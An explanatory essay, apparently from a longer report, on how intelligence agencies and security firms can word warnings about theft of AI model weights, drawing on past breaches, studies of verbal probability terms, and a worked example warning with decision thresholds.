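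The FBI then depended on the DNC for its investigation. According to CyberScoop, the Senate committee concluded that this "victim-driven" approach had hindered some of the bureau's work. A 2020 Defense One article rebutting a conspiracy theory about a missing server was headlined *FBI Got Everything It Asked for in DNC Investigation*. Both can be true if the bureau asked for too little or asked too late. An AI developer should not assume that an agency that calls once and doesn't insist has stopped worrying.

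The White House was also slow. The Senate committee found that the administration did not act immediately on the breach, despite Russia's history of leaking damaging information and the growing number of hacked documents on WikiLeaks. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Wake-up call’: Secretive CIA report to Obama revealed 2016 Russia hacks*, the turning point was intelligence that CIA director John Brennan brought in 2016. That intelligence is still classified, so nobody outside government can tell whether its wording mattered, but the simplest explanation for the change is that officials learned something new.

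### "High confidence" about Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the American government attributes to the Chinese state. In May 2023 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and allied agencies publicly described the group's techniques, which included using a network's own administration tools to avoid detection. In February 2024 they assessed with "high confidence" that the group was positioning itself inside the networks of American infrastructure operators so that it could disrupt their services.

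An operator could easily misunderstand this in two ways. "High confidence" did not state a probability, as in the Iran estimate that Wheaton criticised. It also applied to the group's purpose across many targets, so a particular water company could not learn from it whether anybody was in its network. If the group had entered 50 of 5,000 utilities, the agencies could be completely right about its purpose while a utility with no other evidence would have a 1 per cent chance of having been entered.

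A log search could be worthwhile even at 1 per cent, because it costs little and a disrupted water supply could be disastrous. But the number of operators that searched their networks would not show whether the phrase "high confidence" had persuaded them. The agencies sent everyone the same wording along with technical advice on finding the intruders, and an operator might have acted because of the advice, fear of sabotage or a call from its regulator. To test the phrase's effect, the agencies would need to send some operators the advisory without the phrase.

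Warnings about attacks on the AI industry can have the same gap. A developer that reads about a campaign against "American AI companies" learns something about the attackers but still needs to know whether the sender has any evidence about the developer's own systems.

### The hacker at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online employee forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* article reprinted in the *Honolulu Star-Advertiser*, attributes this account to two people familiar with the incident. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners.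 They also did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

The executives did not regard the breach as a national security matter, since they thought it was the work of a private person with "no known ties to a foreign government". That phrase could describe a hacker whom investigators had checked thoroughly or one about whom they knew almost nothing. The article does not report how likely the executives thought such ties were, or what they had done to look for them.

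The executives also decided without the FBI, which was best placed to test their belief. A company can examine its own logs, but the FBI might recognise the hacker's tools from another case or have information about the person's contacts. Reporting the incident would have been an easy way to get a second opinion, even if a foreign link was "very unlikely". The executives may have feared leaks, distraction or losing control of the investigation, and in 2023 they had less reason to worry about what a foreign government could do with OpenAI's technology. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the newspaper in June 2024 that it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society if somebody else owned her company's latest model. The security assessments reported in December 2026 described a much greater potential for harm from misuse of the stolen models.

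Fortune (2024) repeated that the hacker "was not thought to be associated with a foreign government" but left out that this was the view of the company's own executives, who had an interest in the incident being minor.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said the firing was politically motivated. The company denied that his security concerns had led to it and disputed his description of its security.

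In this account, OpenAI's executives made their own judgment from incomplete evidence and treated it as settled enough not to involve the government. No outsider had warned them, so the case doesn't test how executives respond to estimative language. A developer that receives a warning will probably also make its own judgment, and may keep it even if the agency disagrees.

### Trust, lawyers and too many warnings

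People who ignored or played down these warnings and incidents often had reasons that better wording would not have removed, such as distrust of the sender. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, found that when it is unclear who carried out a cyberattack, members of the public fall back on what they already think of the suspected country, and give a rival the benefit of the doubt less often than an ally. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* tested how endorsements from politicians, intelligence agencies and independent groups affect belief in claims about who carried out an attack, and found that Americans were politically divided, especially over the threat from Russia. Neither study was about company executives, but executives also have political opinions that could affect whether they trust a warning.

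By 2026, the disputes over the CIA's retracted reports and the assessment of Russian interference had given American executives more reason to question an agency's motives. Curlee (2026) argued in *What They Want to Hear*, published in July by the legal site Lawfare, that firings and cancelled security clearances were teaching intelligence staff to keep quiet. If she is right, a developer might receive fewer or milder warnings than the evidence justifies. An executive who believes that the administration exaggerates the Chinese threat would instead suspect that the warnings are too frequent or too strong.

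Executives can include their distrust of a warning in the calculation. Suppose an agency puts the probability of theft at 70 per cent, and an executive thinks there is a one-in-four chance that politics shaped the warning so thoroughly that it carries no information. Without the warning, the executive would put the probability at 10 per cent. The combined estimate is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 10 = 55 per cent. This is below the 60 per cent threshold for the $60 million halt in the Model X example, so the halt is no longer justified, but the credential reset is still worth its cost by a wide margin. An executive who refuses to do anything because the agency is "political" must believe that the warning carries almost no information.

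The burden of acting explains less than one might expect in the DNC and OpenAI cases, because calling the FBI is easy. It would matter much more if a developer had to stop training a model. Executives who don't want to stop may then look for doubts in the wording, and "moderate confidence" makes doubt easy to find. Outsiders could not distinguish this from an honest misreading.

Lawyers could also influence the decision. If a law or contract requires a company to notify somebody once it has reason to believe a theft has happened, an agency's written "likely" could trigger that duty, while a vague phone call might not. The company's general counsel would then have a reason to prefer the phone call, or to ask colleagues not to repeat the word in emails. Either would make the warning harder for later readers to understand. Neither the DNC nor the OpenAI case provides evidence that this happened.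 However, OpenAI's reason for staying silent publicly resembles a lawyer's test, because it depended on whether the hacker had taken other people's information, not on how valuable the stolen material was.

Many warnings also give the recipient nothing specific to look for. The experiments avoided this problem by giving participants a clear choice, such as whether to salt a road or approve a raid. The developer of Model X has to work out what its choices are, and may search its logs for the wrong month because the date of the copying was secret. If the search finds nothing, it can look like a considered response even though the developer guessed where to look.

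The number of warnings matters as well. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that tornado deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher when the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between places or periods. This evidence comes from real emergencies, unlike the salting experiment, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the researchers could not fully account for. Flare, a security vendor, reported in *6 Key Findings from the SANS CTI Survey* (2026) that 91 per cent of security chiefs considered threat intelligence valuable, but only 26 per cent said that it significantly influenced their decisions. Flare blamed the way analysts present it, but 26 per cent may be reasonable if most threat reports don't require a decision.

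A developer can reduce warning fatigue by sorting warnings by sender and subject before they reach an executive. An FBI notice that names the company's weight store should not arrive in the same inbox, with the same amber label, as a vendor's monthly list of dangerous websites.

### Rules that a developer can set in advance

Frontier safety frameworks, in which AI developers publish how they will handle dangerous capabilities, seem a natural place for a rule about warnings. Their security commitments describe protections against theft. Anthropic's ASL-3, for example, specifies the kinds of attackers that the protections should stop. Such a commitment does not by itself cover what an executive should do when the FBI considers a theft 60 per cent likely and the company has found nothing in its own logs. The company also has to decide which responses start at which probability, who can order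 them at night and who informs the government.

A published rule would make it harder for a board to postpone an amber risk, but if it promised a halt whenever an agency wrote "likely", a foreign service could shut down a laboratory with one convincing forgery. The company's lawyers would also have an even stronger reason to keep that word out of writing. Both problems would be smaller if the rule began with verifying the sender and resetting credentials, which take little effort, and then had named people decide within a fixed time whether to halt.

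### How much better wording could be worth

The Model X figures give a rough idea of how much the wording matters compared with the other obstacles. Suppose the agency means 70 per cent and the security chief reads "likely" as 40 per cent. The company still resets its credentials, because that is worthwhile at any probability above 4 per cent, but it doesn't halt work. The misreading costs it $10 million on average (0.70 × 100 − 60). If the duty officer instead takes the call for a prank and nobody acts, the company also loses the benefit of the reset, worth another $33 million (0.70 × 50 − 2).

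A misreading in the other direction costs even less. If the agency means 57 per cent and the chief executive hears 75, the company halts work when it should have continued, and loses $3 million on average. Errors close to a threshold cost little because halting and continuing are almost equally good there. Wording costs more when it leads the reader to a probability far from the sender's estimate, as "possible" or "unconfirmed" might.

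These amounts are based on invented figures and count only the developer's own losses. The halt is justified by the public's threshold of 6 per cent, even at the security chief's reading of 40 per cent. The company would still carry on because its own threshold is 60 per cent, which the agency's wording cannot lower.

The experiments suggest that AI developers would probably treat a warning somewhat differently, and might make better use of it, if it gave a probability instead of only a word or a recommendation. The officers in the hostage study changed their support by less than one point out of seven, and the students who saw the chance of frost saved about $40 to $60 a night on decisions that cost around $1,000. Nobody knows whether the effect on company executives would be larger or smaller, since they have far more at stake but can also call the agency and ask what it meant.

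## Ways to word a warning so that it is understood

Printing the probability range beside the word, as in "likely (55–80%)", can save an executive the time of calling the agency to ask what "likely" means. Experiments have compared this format with a separate table of definitions, and other studies have tested numbers alone and scales fitted to everyday usage. Advice on the rest of a warning, such as how to explain confidence or what to ask the reader to do, is based more on the agencies' own standards and on reasoning than on experiments.

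### A table of definitions or a range in the sentence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, also writes about uncertain matters for non-specialists. Its reports use fixed terms such as "very likely", which means a probability above 90 per cent, and define them in a table. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested how the public in 24 countries reads these terms. Almost 11,000 people gave valid answers, in 17 languages. They read eight sentences from the reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group could consult the table, while the other saw the range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

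In every sample, readers put the probabilities closer to 50 per cent than intended. About 27 per cent of estimates fell within the official range when readers had the table, and about 40 per cent when the range was in the sentence. The improvement was greatest at the ends of the scale. According to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), agreement with the official range rose from 16 to 32 per cent for "very unlikely" and from 19 to 37 per cent for "very likely". Readers in different languages also came closer to agreeing on what each term meant, which would help a developer with staff from many countries.

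Even 40 per cent is poor, and the IPCC's definitions may be partly to blame because they overlap. "Unlikely" covers everything below 33 per cent, including the "very unlikely" range below 10 per cent. ICD 203's bands meet only at their edges, so they make a cleaner test. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran that test with 924 members of the public, more than half of them Australian. Participants read eight statements from American intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what the authors meant by "likely", "very likely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four formats:

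| Where readers could find the official range | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a small box that appeared when the pointer rested on the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The researchers measured overlap by dividing the part shared by the reader's range and the official range by the total span of the two. This measure is harsh on narrow readings. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 70 per cent scores only 40 per cent, because that range covers 10 of the official band's 25 points, even though it lies entirely within the band. The last column is therefore the better guide to how many people understood the word.

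The table and the box failed mainly because people didn't use them. Just under half of those with the table opened it, on average for two of the eight statements. But even people who used the table or the box at least once reached only 44 and 49 per cent overlap, respectively. A separate table would probably do worse in a warning about stolen weights, because somebody at the company will copy the sentence into an email or a slide without the table. A range in brackets might be copied along with the sentence.

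Brackets did not remove every error. Readers still placed "likely" above the middle of its official range and "unlikely" below it. People who were better with numbers agreed more with the scale, while education and political views made no measurable difference. Most AI company directors are probably comfortable with percentages, so they might do better than the public, but the study did not include company directors.

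### Scales that fit how people already use the words

Another remedy is to redefine the phrases to match how people already understand them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each of eight phrases described probabilities from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 10. The researchers averaged the answers into a curve for each phrase and put the boundary between neighbouring phrases where their curves crossed. They then checked the scale against the answers of 27 British analysts.

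On average, the British analysts' readings matched the fitted scale 79 per cent of the time, the American scale 53 per cent, and the scale Britain's Defence Intelligence then used 56 per cent. For most phrases, though, their readings were closer to the American scale than to their own. A simpler version of the method, which used only the number that best suited each phrase, reached 58 per cent, so most of the gain came from asking about the whole range of each phrase's meaning.

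The Canadian analysts gave an average of 23 per cent for "remote chance" and 19 per cent for "very unlikely", although ICD 203 uses "remote" for 1 to 5 per cent. If even analysts read the word as meaning far more than 5 per cent, an agency that calls the chance of a theft "remote" should also give the percentage.

High agreement doesn't make a scale useful, however. A scale with a single band from 0 to 100 per cent would match every reading but convey no information. In the scale that Ho and colleagues fitted to American readers of climate reports, "very likely" begins at 75 per cent instead of 90, so an author who is 97 per cent sure has no word to distinguish that from 80 per cent. The difference could matter to a developer deciding whether to accuse a foreign state in public. The samples of analysts were also small. ODNI would have to approve any change to the scale, whereas any analyst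 can add a range to a sentence.

Budescu recommends doing both. He would also let authors narrow the printed range when their evidence allows it, for example by writing "likely (65–75%)" where the word alone covers 60 to 85. This may be his most useful suggestion for warnings, because a range that only repeats the definition of "likely" is the same in every warning, and a reader may mistake it for the analyst's margin of error. A narrower range gives the developer information about this particular theft, such as whether the estimate is above the 60 per cent at which halting work on Model X becomes worthwhile.

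### Numbers without words

If the number conveys most of the meaning, the sender could perhaps leave out the word. In an online experiment, about 1,200 Canadians and Americans first saw NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60 to 90 per cent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40. They then read an analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, which gave the probability as a word, a word with its range, or the range alone.

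The range alone worked as well as the word with its range on all three measures of agreement, and both worked much better than the word alone. Among people who saw only the word, the typical estimate was close to 50 per cent for both "likely" and "unlikely". About one in nine of them answered roughly 50 per cent with no margin on either side, apparently because they could not turn the word into a number. In each of the other two groups, 0.3 per cent gave that answer.

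Readers in the other studies did not confuse "likely" with "unlikely" this often, so the task may have added to the confusion. The forecast was that half of the civilians would survive or die, and some people may have repeated that fraction. But the conclusion that the word added nothing to the range does not depend on how poorly people understood the word alone.

Adding a word to a number can make readers misjudge the risk. In a medical study, patients who read a side effect's frequency as a word plus a number, such as "common" and "up to 1 in 10", overestimated the risk far more than patients who read only the number. The order of the word and the number also matters. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment with "unlikely", a word that people often attach to outcomes that never occur. People who read "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to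 pick outcomes at or beyond the far end of what was possible, as if they had ignored the number, while those who read "20% chance (unlikely)" erred about equally in both directions.

Leaving out the number also discards information that the analyst had. Forecasters measure this with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the reader believes q, the average score is p × (1 − p) + (q − p)², and the second term is the penalty for believing the wrong number. Suppose that an analyst correctly estimates 57 per cent and writes "likely", and the reader assumes the middle of ICD 203's band for that word, 67.5 per cent. The penalty is (0.675 − 0.57)², or 0.011, on top of an unavoidable 0.245. If the analyst correctly estimates 70 per cent but writes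 "possible", and the reader takes this to mean 40 per cent, the penalty is 0.09 on top of 0.21. Rounding to ICD 203's words therefore loses little accuracy as long as the reader knows the bands, but a word without an agreed meaning can carry a penalty eight times as large.

Numbers alone would suit a security firm that has no prescribed vocabulary. An American intelligence agency has to use one of ICD 203's terms, but it can still get most of the benefit of numbers by putting the number first and the term in brackets, as in "65–75% (likely)".

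### Objections to numbers

*Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that virtually all the intelligence organisations that adopted policies on expressing probability after the Iraq failure chose standardised words. Dhami and Mandel are among the researchers who think these organisations should use numbers instead, but the organisations have reasons for resisting.

The analysts in the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1976 trial feared that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. Their fear has some basis, since *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that numbers drawn from people's judgment tend to be overconfident when researchers compare them with how often the events occur. But writing "likely" instead only hides the overconfidence. Once a number is on record, others can check it and correct the analyst. An analyst who is unsure of the number can give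 a wide range, and shouldn't narrow it without a reason.

Analysts' reluctance to use numbers is a practical obstacle. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, cites Alan Barnes, who found that Canadian analysts thought it hard to calculate a number when the uncertainty came from missing knowledge, and worried about misleading their readers. Barnes nevertheless had his unit add scores out of ten to its wording between 2004 and 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle et al., he reported that his colleagues got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their estimates. This is one manager's account of his own reform, but it agrees with a 1975 CIA handbook, quoted by Marchio, which said it was "relatively easy" to get analysts to switch from words to numerical assessments.

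Several studies have found that people prefer to state probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. Marchio mentions a 1978 government report in which one Pentagon office singled out the Defense Intelligence Agency's percentages for praise.

An agency might also worry that giving a number could expose a source. If its estimate jumps from 55 to 95 per cent within a week, anyone who sees both warnings can guess that it has gained new access, perhaps inside the thief's own organisation. The worry is sound, although moving from "likely" to "almost certain" would reveal almost as much. The agency can give the full band instead of a narrower range, and share the exact figure only in conversation with the developer's security chief.

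Fear of blame may also discourage the use of numbers, since a private firm that puts 30 per cent in writing could face an angry client or a lawsuit if the theft turns out to be real. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that when forecasters gave an event a low probability and it happened, those who had used a number kept more credibility than those who had used words. When the event didn't happen, those who had used words kept more. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. So a firm that fears being wrong about an "unlikely" theft has some reason to prefer the number. A court might see it differently, and a lawyer may still advise the vaguer wording. Analysts in American agencies have less of an excuse for vagueness, because ODNI tells them not to avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong.

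### The words around the number

The sender should give each claim its own likelihood, because even a good estimate misleads when it is attached to the wrong claim, as in the earlier example of a suspicious login. Ordering the claims so that each includes the one before it can help the reader check the probabilities. For example, the sender could list the likelihood that an intruder got in, then that an intruder got in and took a full copy of the weights, then that an intruder got in, took a full copy and worked for a state. The probabilities in such a list can only stay level or fall, so a rise means the sender has made a mistake.

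Confidence is clearer when the sender gives the reasons for it instead of a label. The National Intelligence University could not decide whether to keep "high", "moderate" and "low", but the labels are optional, so a sender can already leave them out. ODNI already asks analysts to describe what affects the quality of their sources, including the sources' access and possible bias, the age of the information and the chance of deception, and to say what causes the remaining uncertainty. "One source with a good record, and traffic logs for half the month" is longer than "moderate confidence", but the security chief can see from it that the other half of the month is worth examining.

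ODNI also asks analysts to name, where appropriate, the indicators that would change a judgment. In a warning to a developer, the most valuable indicators are those that only the developer can see. The sender should say which records would matter and how the estimate would change if they did or did not show signs of theft. If the sender explains only what would confirm the theft, the security team won't know when it can stop worrying.

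A warning that gives a probability as a number should also state the first step to take, in a separate sentence. Collins and Mandel found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, and that numbers did the reverse. A sender who switches from "there is a chance" to "30%" may therefore remove an implied push to investigate. Students who had to decide whether to salt roads did best when they had both advice and a probability. The first step should take little effort and do little harm whether or not a theft occurred, such as saving logs before the system deletes them.

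Whoever delivers the warning can then ask the reader to restate it. Pilots likewise repeat instructions back to the air traffic controller, who can correct a mistake before anyone acts on it. The FBI agent in the earlier example could have asked the duty officer what may have happened, how likely it was, and what the company would do first. The officer would have answered that a foreign government probably had the weights, and the agent could have pointed out that the actor was only linked to a state.

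All this is easier if the two sides agree on vocabulary before anything happens. One page would be enough for the scale, the difference between copying weights and distillation, a telephone number the developer can call to check that a warning is real, and a promise to express any likelihood given by phone as a percentage. A developer can put the page in its contract with a security firm, and could also propose it to the NSA under the partnerships that President Trump ordered in June 2026.

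The company's own staff need the page as much as the sender does. To show this, a developer could adapt Ho and colleagues' study and ask its executives and directors what probability they take each of ICD 203's terms to mean. The exercise would take ten minutes, and if the board's answers for "unlikely" ranged from 5 to 40 per cent, its members would readily see why they need the page.

### Tying estimates to actions

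With an agreed scale, a developer can also decide in advance what each estimate will trigger. The thresholds for Model X were 4 per cent for resetting credentials and 60 per cent for halting work, with the second falling to 27 per cent if the intruder was still inside. They give a rule like this:

| Estimate that a theft happened | Response |
|---|---|
| No number, or a phrase such as "possible" | Check the sender, save the logs, reset credentials and ask for a number the same day |
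| Below 4% | Check the sender and save the logs |
| 4–27% | Also reset credentials and search for an intruder |
| 27–60% | The same, and halt work if the search finds the intruder still inside |
| Above 60% | Halt work, unless the intruder has clearly left or a quick log review is worth more than acting at once |

The rule uses numbers because its limits, 27 and 60 per cent, fall inside the ranges that "unlikely" and "likely" cover. If the rule said "halt work when a theft is likely", a change in the sender's estimate from 54 to 56 per cent would cost the company $60 million. The rows are only starting points for judgment. For example, if the search finds an intruder in the weight store, the probability of theft rises and the developer should move to a lower row of the table.

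The developer should probably share its probability scale with the sender but not the rule for what it will do at each level. An analyst who knows that 60 per cent will stop a laboratory's work might hesitate to write 62, or might write it more readily after a bad experience with the company. ODNI forbids analysts to shape their assessments to support a particular policy, and this is easier to obey if they don't know what action their estimate will trigger.

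The first row covers warnings that give no usable likelihood. Reuters reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the critical level of cyber capability, and that it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. The National Intelligence Council reserves "cannot rule out" for unlikely events, but OpenAI does not have to follow that usage, so outsiders could not tell from the wording whether it considered the danger 5 or 50 per cent probable.

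OpenAI didn't need to settle that before it acted. A rule to "take precautions unless we can rule it out" works like a very low threshold, which makes sense when the burden of the precaution is small compared with the harm. OpenAI also limited the burden by pausing only the work that fell short of its new controls. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the critical level, so in this case the weakly worded warning came before a real danger.

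The statement concerned what a model could do, not theft. OpenAI was also judging its own model, which it could test, and its executives could ask the people who had chosen the words what they meant. A developer that receives "we cannot rule out that somebody copied your weights" from an agency has neither advantage. It can still copy the method by pausing only the systems that hold the weights and lack adequate protection while it asks for a numerical estimate.

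### The warning about Model X, rewritten

The original warning consisted of two sentences. A state-linked actor "likely copied the weights of Model X", and the sender had "moderate confidence in this judgment". Here is an invented replacement, which the FBI might deliver on behalf of the intelligence agencies:

> There is a 65–75% chance (likely) that a state-linked actor copied the complete weights of Model X in September. We mean a copy of the weights themselves, not distillation through your public service.
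>
> Our separate estimates are:
>
> - An intruder entered the servers that hold the weights: 85–95% (very likely)
> - The intruder took a complete copy of Model X: 70–80% (likely)
> - The intruder took a complete copy and was linked to a state: 65–75% (likely)
> - The intruder took only an older model: 5–15% (very unlikely)
> - The intruder still has access: 25–40% (unlikely)
>
> One agency puts the third estimate at about 50% (roughly even chance) because it doubts that our main source saw the events directly.
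>
> We rely on one source who has been reliable in the past and on traffic records for about half of September. If your own records show an unexplained transfer large enough to contain the weights, we would raise our estimate of a complete copy to about 95%. If they cover the whole month and show no such transfer, we would lower it to about 30%.
>
> Today, please save all access and traffic logs from 1 September onwards and reset every credential that can reach the weights. Arrange this by phone, because an intruder may be reading your email.
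>
> To check that this warning is genuine, call your local FBI office on its public number. The agent will ask you to repeat the message in your own words.

The reworded warning gives the probability before the likelihood term, mainly because readers otherwise take "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean something closer to zero than intended. Its ranges are narrower than ICD 203's bands, so they apply to this theft rather than just define the words. The opening sentence still makes sense if somebody copies it into an email by itself. The warning leaves out "we assess", which added nothing to the likelihood, but keeps the term because ICD 203 requires it.

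The list gives separate estimates for claims that "likely copied" had combined. The probabilities in the first three lines decrease, as they must. The fourth line restores the alternative explanation that the tearline left out, and the fifth gives the estimate that most affects the value of a halt. A chief executive who sees 25–40 per cent there has good reason to look for the intruder before anything else.

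This wording replaces "moderate confidence" with the source, the gap in the traffic records and the reason for one agency's doubt. An official may have to delete some of this to protect the source. If so, writing "one agency puts this at about 50%, for reasons we cannot share" would be better than dropping the disagreement. The official should also try hard to keep "September", which the first tearline left out.

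The estimate of 75 per cent is consistent with the two possible results of the log review if the sender expects the logs to point to theft about 69 times in 100 (0.69 × 95 + 0.31 × 30 = 75). Unlike the original warning, this one lets the developer compare halting work at once with waiting a week for the logs. With the earlier figures for Model X, halting at once would gain an average of $15 million. Waiting would gain about $24 million if nothing got worse in the meantime, but only about $8 million if the intruder kept working and cut the share of the loss that a halt could avert from 20 to 15 per cent.

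The request to save the logs comes first because a company that keeps them for only 30 days may be losing September's records while its executives discuss the warning. The reset is justified at any of the listed probabilities. The public telephone number is for a duty officer who suspects a prank, as the contractor at the Democratic National Committee did.

The new warning is around 250 words, roughly ten times as long as the old one, and somebody will shorten it. The security chief can choose what to keep by writing the short version. For the board, a line that fits on the slide that used to say "amber" might read "Model X: 65–75% chance that a state-linked actor has a complete copy; credentials reset; log review due Friday".
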